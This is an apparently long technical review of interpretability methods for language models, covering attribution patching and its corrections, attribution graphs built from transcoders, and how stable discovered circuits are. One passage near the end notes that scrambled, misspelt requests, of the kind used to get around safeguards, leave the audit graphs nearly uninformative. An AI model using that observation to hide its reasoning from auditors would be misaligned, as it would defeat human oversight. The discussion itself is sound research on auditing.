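The random-guessing theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear. Attribution patching is linear, because when the metric is a sum of functions that each depend on one activation, the gradient for an activation depends only on its own function. But it is not complete, since in the saturated example the metric changes by −1 and the estimate is 0. The theorem therefore doesn't apply directly to attribution patching or EAP. For a small enough change to an activation, both methods give the right sign wherever the slope is not zero.

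Completeness is an odd requirement for a whole network, because components in later layers depend on those in earlier ones. If one head's output determines a later head's output, which determines the metric, swapping either output changes the metric by the full amount, and the two scores sum to twice the change. Nanda notes that attributions add up within a layer but not across layers. Completeness makes sense only for a set of activations that together determine the output, such as everything that passes from one layer to the next.

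If the activations in such a set all move together in straight lines, the path average is IG with that layer as its input, so it is complete and linear. The theorem then applies if its other premises hold. EAP-IG is not guaranteed to be complete for internal components. In the example, the only component scored −⅔, but the metric changed by −1.

Activation patching, like occlusion, is not complete, but it follows from the definitions that the proof still covers it. The proof uses only models without interactions, and on those models patching one activation gives the same value, up to sign, as every complete and linear method with the same baseline. A correct patching score can therefore be no better than random guessing for inferring how the metric responds to small changes in the activation.

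That conclusion assumes that some of the baseline lies outside the range in question. In patching, the baseline is a single value, the activation on the other prompt. That value lies outside the range if a researcher asks what happens when the activation changes slightly. But patching is meant to answer what happens when the activation takes exactly that value, so for this question the assumption is false and activation patching gives the right answer.

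The class of models also has to be rich enough, as it is when a large ReLU network follows the activation. Most language models use smooth activation functions, which can only approximate sharp corners. This makes little difference here, because two smooth curves can also have the same values at both ends of a swap and opposite slopes at its start.

The table below shows three possible functions of an activation that a swap changes from 2 to 0. The last column gives the true effect of instead changing the activation to 1, a value that might be its average over many prompts.

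| Metric | Activation patching, 2 to 0 | Attribution patching, 2 to 0 | Activation patching, 2 to 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - a)$ | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| $a/2$ | −1 | −1 | −½ |
| $2a - 3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(a - 1)$ | −1 | 2 | 1 |

Activation patching gives −1 in every row, but replacing the activation with its average would leave the metric unchanged, lower it or raise it, depending on the row. Attribution patching distinguishes the rows because it uses the slope at 2, which also makes it misestimate the effect of the original swap in two of them. Correcting these errors brings its scores closer to those of activation patching, so they become more reliable for the original swap but no more informative about other swaps. Unlike the loan applicant, a circuit researcher has the model and can run the other swap too.

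### How accurate the estimates are

Nanda compared attribution patching with activation patching on the IOI task in GPT-2 Small. The two methods agreed well for the outputs and internal parts of attention heads. They agreed poorly for the residual stream (the running total to which every layer adds its output) and for the first MLP layer (the block of neurons after the first attention layer). Attribution patching is a linear estimate, which works best for small changes, and replacing the whole residual stream is a large change. The first MLP layer seems to act as an extension of the word embeddings, and there is little reason to expect the model to behave linearly between two words.

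Syed and colleagues tested EAP on a small model that completes Python documentation. The EAP scores explained only 27 per cent of the variance in the activation-patching scores ($R^2 = 0.27$), and the best-fitting line had a slope of 0.531. They conclude that attribution patching makes effects look about twice as large as they are. This doesn't follow if the line is an ordinary least-squares fit of the activation-patching scores on the EAP scores. The slope of such a line is the correlation times the ratio of the two standard deviations, so a slope of 0.531 and a correlation of $\sqrt{0.27} = 0.52$ imply that the standard deviations are nearly equal. The EAP scores would then be noisy rather than generally too large, although some of the largest ones did overstate the effect.

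Despite these errors, EAP recovered circuits found by hand better than ACDC, an automated method based on activation patching, when results were combined across three tasks. Recovering a known circuit is therefore weak evidence that the individual scores are accurate, because EAP only needs to rank enough of the right edges highly to do so.

Attribution patching can also fail completely because of the choice of metric. The ACDC paper recommended KL divergence, which measures how far the patched model's output distribution has moved from the original. KL divergence is never negative and is zero before any patch, so the unpatched model is at a minimum, where every gradient is zero. Attribution patching therefore gives every component a score of zero. Syed and colleagues avoided the problem by using task metrics such as the difference between two answers' scores.

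Attribution patching can be useful even when it disagrees with activation patching. GPT-2 Small has backup heads that compensate when an earlier head stops working, so patching the earlier head may barely change the metric. Nanda observes that the gradient only partly captures this compensation, so attribution patching may still rate the earlier head as important. A researcher who wants to know which heads the model normally uses may prefer that result, even though it is wrong about the effect of patching.

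Kramár and colleagues focused on false negatives, which are important components with scores near zero. A researcher can catch false positives by running activation patching on the highest-scoring components, but will never check those at the bottom of the list. Kramár and colleagues found two causes of false negatives in language models, saturation and cancellation, and their method AtP\* has a remedy for each.

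Saturation often occurs in attention. A head converts its scores for earlier words into weights through a softmax, which flattens out when one word gets nearly all the weight. If only one score changes, that word's weight follows an S-shaped curve. Suppose a swap lowers the score from 6 to 0. The weight falls from 0.998 to 0.5, but extrapolating from the slope at 6 gives a fall of only 0.015, about one thirty-fourth of the true change. AtP\* recomputes the softmax with the swapped value and uses the gradient only for what comes after. Doing this for all the queries and keys, the activations that determine the scores, takes less compute than two extra runs of the model.

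Cancellation occurs when a component's direct effect on the output and its indirect effect through later layers have opposite signs. If the direct effect is 1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.95, the total is 0.05. Overestimating the indirect effect by 5 per cent changes it to −0.9975 and reduces the estimated total to 0.0025, a twentieth of the true value. AtP\* repeats the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute values of the estimates. In a 12-layer model where the indirect effect passes through a single later layer, the component's score would rise to about 0.09, which is nearly twice the true effect but large enough that the component no longer looks irrelevant.

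Three neurons in Pythia-12B, an open language model, illustrate how much this remedy helped. In two of them, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times the total effect, as cancellation would produce. The third had no direct effect, so if cancellation caused its low score, different indirect effects must have cancelled each other. Some false negatives may remain even after both remedies. Kramár and colleagues estimate how large they could be by patching random groups of low-scoring components.

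### Correcting for curvature

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, derive a more general correction. With $\delta = a' - a$, a smooth metric satisfies

$$M(a + \delta) - M(a) = \nabla M(a) \cdot \delta + \tfrac12\, \delta^\top H \delta + r$$

where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the metric at $a$, and $r$ is a remainder. Attribution patching keeps only the first term. Zhang and Wang add the second, which they compute without building the whole matrix, and they use the ratio of the two terms as a reliability score:

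$$\tilde R = \frac{|\tfrac12\, \delta^\top H \delta|}{|\nabla M(a) \cdot \delta|}$$

A small value suggests that the estimate is trustworthy, and a value near 1 means that curvature could change its sign.

For $M(a) = a^3$ and a swap from 1 to 0.5, the true change is −0.875. Attribution patching gives −1.5, and the Hessian term adds 0.75, so the corrected estimate is −0.75. The reliability score is 0.5. If the swap goes from 1 to −1, the true change is −2 and attribution patching gives −6. The Hessian term is 12, so the corrected estimate is +6, which has the wrong sign and is further from the true change than the uncorrected estimate. Dividing the swap into $K$ smaller steps and correcting each one reduces the bound on the remainder by a factor of $K^2$, and five steps give an estimate of −1.68.

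A single step of the correction does not fix the estimate for the saturated example, because the gradient and the second derivative are both zero at 2, which also leaves the reliability score undefined. With five steps the estimate is −0.8, because two of the five starting points lie on the sloping part of the function. Zhang and Wang's error bound assumes that the Hessian changes gradually along the swap, and a ReLU's corner violates this assumption.

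They tested the method on models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. For each prompt they took the five components with the largest true effects and divided the average error in their scores by the range of true effects. Some of the results, in per cent, were:

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction | IG, one head at a time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
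| GPT-2, IOI | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual recall | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | not run |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | not run |
| Gemma-2-9B, factual recall | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 | not run |

On Pythia-410M, the one-step correction more than doubled the error, as one would expect from the cubic example when the swap is large. On factual recall, where the corrupted prompt contains a random word, the correction helped little. In their text, Zhang and Wang cite error reductions of 72 to 90 per cent for attention heads, but only one of the 14 model-and-task pairs in their main table improved by more than 62 per cent after one step.

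The IG column is harder to explain. Averaging the gradient as one head's activation changes should converge to activation patching, yet ten steps left an error of about 41 per cent on Gemma's factual recall. For Pythia-410M on IOI, their comparison implies an error of about 18.5 per cent even with 35 steps. Perhaps the metric curves too sharply for 10 or 35 steps to capture. Otherwise, the errors must have a source besides curvature, such as rounding or a mismatch between the path and the patch, and approximating the curve better would not remove them.

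Zhang and Wang also argue that most of the error comes from the network downstream of the patched component. Across three model families, the curvature of the full network was 2 to 66 times that of the component's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated. This comparison is weaker than it looks. If $f$ is a neuron's activation function, $z$ its input and $D$ everything downstream, then

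$$\frac{d^2 M}{dz^2} = D'(f(z))\, f''(z) + D''(f(z))\, f'(z)^2$$

Even if the downstream network were perfectly linear ($D'' = 0$), the full curvature would be $f''$ multiplied by $D'$, which varies from neuron to neuron. The ratio of 2 to 66 therefore doesn't measure downstream non-linearity alone.

Another of their results even suggests that the activation function matters for neurons. The correction reduced the error by 56 to 67 per cent when they patched neurons before the activation function but by only 2 to 7 per cent when they patched them after it, although the downstream network was the same. Their argument is stronger for attention head outputs, which enter the residual stream without passing through an activation function, so any curvature must arise later.

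The reliability score was a useful warning but produced many false alarms. On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 40 per cent of components. It caught 89 per cent of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36 per cent of the flagged estimates were that bad. In GPT-2, attribution patching understated the effect of one attention head on IOI by a factor of 4.4 and ranked it 27th, when its true rank was 7th. The head had a reliability score of 1.32, and the correction moved it up to 12th.

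The compute required limits how useful the correction is. Zhang and Wang propose computing the reliability score for every component and then correcting only those with a high score. But the numerator of the score is the correction itself, so anyone who has computed the score can apply a one-step correction with no extra compute. They describe their method as the only second-order correction that fits a typical research budget for models with 8 billion parameters or more. By their own account, though, it takes one forward and two backward passes per component, whereas activation patching, which they used to measure the true effects in their comparison, takes one forward pass and gives the exact effect.

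### Learning from a few exact patches

In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) found that the errors of many components on a single prompt have the same sign. Their method, Guided-AP, runs exact patches on a small, representative sample of components and adds the median error to the estimates for all the others. It then uses its remaining exact patches on the components with the largest estimated effects.

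On Gemma-2-9B, Guided-AP with 256 exact patches per layer lowered the average error on three tasks by 17 to 26 per cent, compared with spending the same running time only on checking the largest estimates. On Qwen3-32B the reduction was 14 to 18 per cent. The components used to calculate the median error have to be a representative sample. When Zhang and colleagues used those with the largest estimates instead, the average error rose in eight of nine settings.

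Adding the same number to every unchecked score does not change their order, unless they are ranked by absolute size. On Gemma-2-9B, the ten largest effects were almost always found with or without this shift. The single-prompt correction therefore improves estimates of effect size more than it helps find a circuit's components.

Zhang and colleagues also learned a separate correction for each attention head from earlier prompts of the same task. On factual recall, this lowered the error in the heads' average effects by 75 to 79 per cent without any exact patches on the new prompts. On IOI in Qwen2.5-7B, it raised the error by 52 per cent. A likely reason is that the method had measured heads mostly on prompts where their estimated effects were large, and the errors on those prompts may not be typical. A correction makes an average more accurate only if it has the right sign and is less than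 twice the size of the error. If the average is 0.10 too low, adding 0.25 makes it 0.15 too high.

Even accurate scores for single components do not determine what a group of components does, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. For the product $a_1 a_2$, for example, the exact scores add up to twice the joint effect. A researcher who selects a circuit from such scores therefore has to test it by jointly patching its components or everything outside it.

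## Attribution graphs and the replacement model

Attribution patching makes errors when the network's response is nonlinear between the two activations. Building a copy of the model in which each internal quantity affects the next exactly linearly, and computing the attributions there, avoids these errors. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) does this for two Anthropic models, an 18-layer research model and the already released Claude 3.5 Haiku. For each prompt, it builds an attribution graph whose edges give the direct contribution of one quantity to another. The edges are computed exactly, but they describe the copy, which may reach its answer by different steps from the original.

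### How to build a graph

Much of the nonlinearity in a language model comes from its MLP layers. A transcoder is trained to stand in for an MLP layer, predicting the layer's output from its input through many features, only a few of which are active at once. These features are internal quantities, such as one that responds to the word "digital", rather than inputs to the model. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) proposed transcoders for circuit analysis because they imitate what an MLP does. A sparse autoencoder only reconstructs activations at one place in the model, so researchers who use one must still trace effects through the MLP's neurons.

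Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and of every later one. If $x^\ell$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, the features $a^\ell$ and the predicted MLP output $\hat y^\ell$ are

$$a^\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^\ell x^\ell), \qquad \hat y^\ell = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell} a^{\ell'}$$

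JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and otherwise returns zero. Training minimises the squared prediction error plus a penalty on active features. The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, an average of 88 active per token, and a normalised error of about 11.5 per cent. The largest for Haiku had 30 million features, 235 active per token, and an error of 21.7 per cent.

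The replacement model is the original model with the transcoder substituted for all the MLPs. Its errors build up from layer to layer, so Ameisen and colleagues construct a local version for each prompt. At every layer and token, they add a constant equal to the difference between the true MLP output and the transcoder's prediction. They also freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws from earlier ones, and the denominators used to rescale the residual stream, at their values on that prompt. The local replacement model then reproduces the original's outputs exactly on this prompt. This match is not evidence in favour of the transcoder, because it would be just as exact with every feature switched off, when the constants would supply the whole MLP output.

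The nodes of the graph are the active features, the embeddings of the prompt's tokens, the constants (called error nodes) and the most likely output tokens. An edge from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ has the value

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$ and $w_{s \to t}$ is the amount that one unit of $s$ adds to the pre-activation of $t$, the number that $t$'s JumpReLU receives. The weight depends on what $s$ writes, how the residual stream and the frozen attention heads carry it, and how strongly $t$'s encoder responds to it. Software finds all the edges into a target with one backward pass that blocks gradients through the MLPs and everything frozen. Error nodes have no incoming edges.

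Take a graph with three nodes: a source feature $s$ on an earlier token, an error node $e$ and a target feature $t$. Suppose that $s$ writes the vector $(2, 1)$ per unit of activation, that a single frozen head passes half of it on to $t$'s token, and that $t$'s encoder adds up the two coordinates. The weight is then $0.5 \times (2 + 1) = 1.5$, and if $s$ has an activation of 2, the edge is 3. With an edge of 0.5 from the error node and a bias of −1,

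$$h_t = A_{s \to t} + A_{e \to t} + b_t = 3 + 0.5 - 1 = 2.5$$

(The published formula for $h_t$ sums the weights $w$ where it should sum the edges, and it has no bias term.) If the threshold of $t$ is 1.2, the activation of $t$ is also 2.5.

Even a short prompt can give a graph with millions of edges, so the last step is pruning. Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of each edge and divide it by the total arriving at its target. In the example, $s$ supplies 86 per cent of the input to $t$, and the error node supplies 14 per cent. With these shares in a matrix $P$, the influence of each node on every other, summed over all paths, is

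$$B = P + P^2 + P^3 + \dots = (I - P)^{-1} - I$$

If $t$ supplies half of the input to the output token and $s$ reaches that token only through $t$, the influence of $s$ is 0.43. Default pruning keeps the nodes that account for about 80 per cent of the influence on the output, and then the edges that account for about 98 per cent of the influence that remains. This cuts the number of nodes roughly tenfold and edges roughly 500-fold.

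Finally, they group similar features by hand. For the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model continues with "DAG", the finished diagram has three main paths. Each leads from features for one of the last three words of the name to features that promote that word's first letter, and then to features that promote "DAG".

### Which premises of the theorem hold for an edge

With attention and normalisation frozen, the pre-activation $h_t$ of a target $t$ is a weighted sum of its sources' activations plus a bias $b_t$. IG, SHAP, occlusion and gradient times input therefore agree, as they do on any linear model. With a baseline of zero activation, each gives source $s$ the value $a_s w_{s \to t}$, which is the edge from $s$ to $t$. The edges into $t$ add up to $h_t - b_t$, the change in pre-activation from the baseline. The edges are therefore complete and linear attributions,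 and their baseline lies outside any range around $a_s$ that doesn't include zero.

The random-guessing theorem still doesn't apply, because a frozen pre-activation has the same slope everywhere, which violates the theorem's assumption about how rich the models are. Active features are positive, so an edge has the same sign as the slope, and dividing the edge by $a_s$ gives the slope. In the example, each unit of change in $s$ changes $h_t$ by 1.5.

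This guarantee is for the pre-activation of $t$. The activation, which is what later features receive, also depends on the threshold:

| Activation of $s$ | Edge from $s$ | Pre-activation of $t$ | Activation of $t$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 3 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |

Halving $s$ lowers the pre-activation by 1.5 but the activation by 2.5, because $t$ switches off. Removing $s$ altogether lowers the activation by no more than 2.5, although the edge is 3. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes freezing as removing all the non-linearities from the local replacement model. Ameisen and colleagues note more precisely that the thresholds remain, and they compare the local model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function near one point but may diverge further away.

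The thresholds matter most for indirect effects. A source may influence the output only through a chain of other features, and the output of a network with many thresholds can change slope as sharply as the theorem requires. Multiplying the weights along each path and adding up the paths gives the gradient in the local replacement model. This gradient correctly predicts the effect of changes too small to push any feature across its threshold, but researchers usually want to know what happens when a feature is absent.

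The influence scores used for pruning ignore signs, so they are not complete attributions. If $s$ raises the output by 1 along one path and lowers it by 1 along another, its net effect is zero, but its influence may be large. Ignoring signs is useful for pruning, because components whose effects cancel are easy to miss with attribution patching. But it also means researchers should not read an influence score as the size of an effect.

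A baseline of zero also leaves out every inactive feature, for the same reason that gradient times input assigns no attribution to black pixels. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and give an example from Haiku. Features for known names suppress a group of "can't answer" features, so the model answers a question about Michael Jordan partly because these features are off. The suppressed features don't appear in the graph by default. The researchers found them by comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin", which amounts to choosing a more informative baseline.

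### Whether the replacement model computes as the original does

The simplest test of a transcoder is to run the replacement model without error constants and without freezing anything. With the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model, the most likely next token matched the original's on 50 per cent of prompts. These prompts were moderately hard, as the original got them right but with a confidence below 80 per cent. The test is also strict, since a single error early in the model can spoil the output. *DifFRACT* (2026) ran a similar test on the image generator FLUX.1[schnell]. With transcoders replacing all 32 MLPs and no error constants, the model still produced qualitatively the same images.

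Matching outputs is not enough, however, because two different mechanisms can produce the same output. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, shows how this can happen to a transcoder even within one layer. His model takes the absolute value of each coordinate of its input, and a transcoder can copy it exactly with two features per coordinate. He then repeated one input, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \dots)$, throughout the training data. When $p$ made up 5 per cent of the data, the transcoder acquired a feature for $p$ as a whole, with the output

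$$p \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(\lambda\, p \cdot x - b)$$

For example, with $\lambda = 1$ and $b = 2$, the three edges at $x = p$ are each 1 and the bias is −2. They sum to a pre-activation of 1, and the feature outputs exactly $p$, so the error node is zero. If the first coordinate is then set to 0, the original model's first output falls to 0 and the other two stay at 1. In the transcoder, the pre-activation falls to 0, so all three outputs fall to 0 unless another feature compensates. The edges therefore describe the transcoder correctly but not the original model.

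The training objective rewards this feature because it handles $p$ with one active feature instead of three. As a possible remedy, Olah suggests penalising differences between the transcoder's derivatives and the MLP's, which largely removed the memorised feature in the toy example. He calls the work very preliminary and suspects that real transcoders shouldn't match the derivatives perfectly, since some derivatives are by-products of the model spreading its features over shared neurons. But the penalty targets the right quantity, because predicting the effect of changing a coordinate depends on derivatives, and ordinary training compares only outputs.

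### Different transcoders give different graphs

Researchers outside Anthropic can now build these graphs. Anthropic released *circuit-tracer*, an open-source library developed by two of its research fellows, Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski. It computes the graph for a model that already has transcoders, and lets the user change feature values and observe the output. A second library, *CLT-Forge* (2026), is for cross-layer transcoders. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind, have published replications and extensions.

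Graphs for the same prompt can differ depending on the kind of transcoder used. A per-layer transcoder writes only to the layer it replaces, so per-layer transcoders need a new feature wherever a model repeats a computation. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found a path of seven Copenhagen features with per-layer transcoders, and the cross-layer transcoder reduced this path to features in layer 1. On a similar prompt about capitals, the average path from input to output was 3.7 steps long with per-layer transcoders and 2.3 with the cross-layer one.

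Shorter paths are easier to read, but they may leave out steps the model takes. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge this for the Copenhagen prompt. In the per-layer graph, Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and the Copenhagen and Denmark features then reinforce each other. The cross-layer graph cannot show this.

Training may even encourage such omissions. The sparsity penalty for a cross-layer feature depends on the norm of its concatenated decoder vectors. For a feature that writes equally strongly to four layers, this norm is only twice that of a feature that writes to one layer at the same strength, since $\sqrt{4} = 2$, while four separate features would incur four penalties. The penalty therefore favors one early feature that writes to many layers, whether the later layers merely repeat it or use it to compute something new.

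*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (ICML 2026) demonstrates the problem on a small model with a known circuit. The model computes whether exactly one of $a$ and $b$ is true and exactly one of $c$ and $d$ is true. Its first layer checks the two pairs, and its second layer combines the results. A per-layer transcoder recovered both steps. A cross-layer transcoder also reproduced every output, but it computed the final answer directly from first-layer features and used none in the second layer, even though the original model fails when its only second-layer neuron is removed. The model has only 16 possible inputs, so a small lookup table can replace the second step. The example therefore proves that the failure is possible, but doesn't show that it is common in large models.

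The same researchers also compared graphs for Gemma 2 2B, an open Google model, as it recited the MIT software licence and reached the word "sell" in a list of verbs. In the per-layer graph, general features for lists of present-tense verbs combined with features that promote forms of "sell". The cross-layer graph had no counterpart to the verb features and connected the output mainly to the earliest layers, as if the model had memorised the text. When the researchers moderately suppressed the verb features in the model, it predicted "selling" instead, and suppressing them had a similar effect on a made-up licence. This is good evidence that the model uses these features, but it doesn't prove that the rest of the per-layer graph is right. Different groups had also trained the two transcoders, so the difference between the graphs may not come only from the transcoders' design.

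This disagreement is more serious than the one between SHAP and the gradient, which can both be correct because they measure different things. Here the two graphs conflict on whether the model computes an intermediate step, so at most one of them can be right. Only an experiment on the original model can determine which.

The scores that researchers usually report for graphs cannot settle the matter either. Ameisen and colleagues use two, both based on error nodes. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that comes through paths starting at the prompt's tokens rather than at error nodes. The completeness score is the share of the input to important nodes that comes from features or tokens rather than error nodes. This is unrelated to completeness in SHAP and IG, so "explained input" is a clearer name.

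| Transcoder | Prompts | Replacement score | Explained input |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ameisen and colleagues, per-layer | 1 | 0.37 | 0.78 |
| Ameisen and colleagues, cross-layer | 1 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| *Cross-Layer TopK*, fixed number of active features per layer | 100 | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| *Cross-Layer TopK*, budget shared between layers | 100 | 0.617 | 0.902 |

*Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) compares ways of allocating a limited number of active features and attributes its gain to better reconstruction. A transcoder with smaller errors leaves less of the computation unexplained. But in the toy model with four inputs, both transcoders had no error, so both graphs would score 1, even though one shows the wrong circuit.

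According to the review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), published studies rank transcoders and sparse autoencoders differently on reconstruction quality, perhaps partly because researchers tune the training for their own method.

### What interventions confirm

Researchers test a graph by changing a feature, writing the altered output into the original model and measuring the downstream effects. Ameisen and colleagues removed every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts, one at a time. The influence of one feature on another, computed from the graph, had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. This is encouraging, but the comparison used absolute values, so it did not test whether the graph predicts the right direction.

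Part of the agreement is also automatic. The experiments froze the attention patterns, as the graph does, so an edge between two features is the same linear calculation in both. Ameisen and colleagues write that such direct effects are "nearly forced to be confirmed". The informative cases are indirect effects, where changing one feature changes a second, which changes a third.

They therefore also applied the same perturbations to the local replacement model and the original, and compared the resulting changes. One layer later, the two changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. When two vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.8, rescaling them can't reduce this error below $1 - 0.8^2 = 0.36$. If these averages are typical of single cases, the replacement model gets the size of the change roughly right after one layer, and most of the error is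 in the direction of the change.

Errors compound over several layers, so the predicted size of an intervention's effect can be badly wrong. Ameisen and colleagues suspect this happens because the normalisation is frozen, whereas in the original model it limits such changes. Larger transcoders had worse errors in size, even though they reconstruct the activations better. A small reconstruction error therefore doesn't reliably indicate that a graph predicts the effects of interventions well.

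Their case studies test particular mechanisms. Haiku completes "36+59=" with 95, and the graph has one path for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. When the researchers suppressed the features for a final 6, the answer became 98, which keeps the tens digit and has the same last digit as 9 + 9. But suppressing the features for a final 9 gave 91, where 6 + 6 would suggest 92. These results support the separation into paths better than they support the detailed account of how the last digit is computed.

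Two choices made effects easier to find. The researchers often had to set features to negative values, because setting them to zero changed the output too little, and they typically reported the range of layers where the intervention had the largest effect. Such experiments can confirm that a feature pushes the output in the expected direction, but they are weak evidence about how much it contributes. Ameisen and colleagues themselves call the validation "very coarse".

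Pruning moves the diagrams that readers see further from the tested model. For one acronym prompt, the share of explained input was 0.87 with 236 nodes, 0.70 with 55 nodes (the default setting) and 0.58 with 27 nodes. Ameisen and colleagues did not measure how much their hand-drawn diagrams explain. They deliberately left out features that are necessary but uninteresting, such as one indicating that the prompt is a maths problem.

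### What frozen attention hides

Interventions that freeze attention cannot measure what attention contributes. In the three-node example, the head passed on half of what $s$ wrote. If a different word in the prompt had made the head attend elsewhere, the edge of 3 would have disappeared. The graph does not show which features keep the head's attention where it is.

For some prompts, attribution graphs leave out the whole explanation. When Haiku continues "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally", the graph has a strong edge from the first "Sally" to the output but doesn't show why the model attended to that word. In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the list of options but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as the correct year. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge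 that their graphs are "essentially useless" in many such cases.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, fill part of this gap. A head computes a score for each earlier token by multiplying information from the token that is looking (the query) with information from the token it may look at (the key). If both are sums of features, the score is

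$$\text{score} = \sum_{i,j} q_i\, k_j\, (u_i^\top W_{QK}\, v_j) + \text{terms for biases and errors}$$

where $q_i$ and $k_j$ are the activations of query and key features, $u_i$ and $v_j$ their directions in the residual stream, and $W_{QK}$ the head's weights. Each term belongs to a pair of features. This avoids the difficulty with $x_1 x_2$, where methods disagreed about how to divide a product between its two factors.

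On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the important heads gave "Sally" a high score partly because a feature for names of aunts and uncles was active on that word. When Kamath and colleagues removed this feature from the keys of 3 to 10 per cent of the model's heads, Haiku began to predict generic names for aunts. They had to change that many heads because others compensated, and fewer than half as many were enough when they froze the attention of the remaining heads. On the multiple-choice question, they found that the heads responded to "correct answer" features, and supported this by weakening those features on option B and adding them to A or C.

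A token's score doesn't fully determine how much attention it gets, because all the tokens' shares must add up to 100 per cent. If two tokens have scores of 2 and 0, the first gets 88 per cent of the attention. If the second token's score rises to 2, the first token's share drops to 50 per cent, although its own score and all the terms in it are unchanged. Kamath and colleagues can inspect the other tokens' scores but have no automatic way to find the ones that matter.

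To track what each head carried, they also replaced transcoders with sparse autoencoders on the residual stream. Effects through the MLPs are then no longer linear, so the edges through those layers are gradient estimates again instead of exact values, with the errors described for attribution patching. Zhang and Wang point out that sparse features may add more curvature, and leave measuring it to future work.

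### Claims about a released model

Researchers have used these graphs to explain safety-relevant behaviour in Claude 3.5 Haiku. One claim is that the model declines to answer by default, through the "can't answer" features, and makes things up when features for familiar names wrongly suppress them. Another is that a general feature for harmful requests collects input from features for specific kinds of harm. Ameisen and colleagues checked their case studies by inhibiting and exciting groups of features in Haiku, and report that this typically had the expected effects on the output and on other features. These results are evidence that the mechanisms exist on the prompts they tested, but they don't establish how many of Haiku's made-up answers or refusals come from them.

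The successful cases were also selected from a larger set of attempts. In a companion paper on Haiku, the same group estimated that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

Extending a finding from one prompt to others is hard because the features are often very specific. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) reports more encouraging results for broad concepts such as toxicity. Its graphs for a concept varied between prompts, but the features that best predicted the concept appeared in them 6 to 21 times as often as a random feature.

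Attribution graphs are particularly weak on unusual prompts. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for password-stealing software in scrambled capitals and misspelt words, the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph could not show what had triggered the refusal. The researchers think the transcoder did badly because the text was so unlike its typical prompts. People who try to get around a model's safeguards often write such text, so auditors are likely to have the least informative graphs for some of the prompts that concern them most.

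## How far discovered circuits agree with one another

Two circuit searches on the same model and task can return different edges if they use different prompts, scoring methods or size limits. Researchers still often write about "the IOI circuit" of a model, as if each task had exactly one.

Most automated methods first score every edge and then select some of them. If $S_e(x_i)$ is the score of edge $e$ on the $i$-th pair of prompts, a typical method averages over $n$ pairs,

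$$\hat S_e = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} S_e(x_i)$$

and keeps the $k$ edges with the largest absolute averages. It then deletes any edge left without a connection to the rest. Here is an invented example with four edges and three prompts.

| Edge | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.90 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.41 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
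| D | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

With $k = 2$ the circuit is A and B. If the average for C rises by 0.02, the circuit becomes A and C. The two circuits share one edge out of three, a Jaccard index of one third. With $k = 3$ the same change has no effect, because the circuit contains A, B and C either way.

Resampling the prompts has a similar effect. There are 27 ways to draw three prompts with replacement, and C replaces B in the eight that leave out prompt 1. Two circuits found this way have an average Jaccard index of 0.72, although they can differ only in whether they include B or C.

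Four explanations are possible, and they predict different things.

| Why B and C change places | Evidence for it |
| --- | --- |
| The scores contain errors | Overlap rises with more prompts or better scores |
| Prompt 1 really uses B and the others use C | Circuits agree within each kind of prompt, and a circuit found on one kind fails on the other |
| B and C are interchangeable routes | Circuits differ even with exact scores, but each works on the other's prompts |
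| The limit of two edges is arbitrary | The scores hardly change, and overlap depends on how many edges one keeps |

### Overlap after resampling

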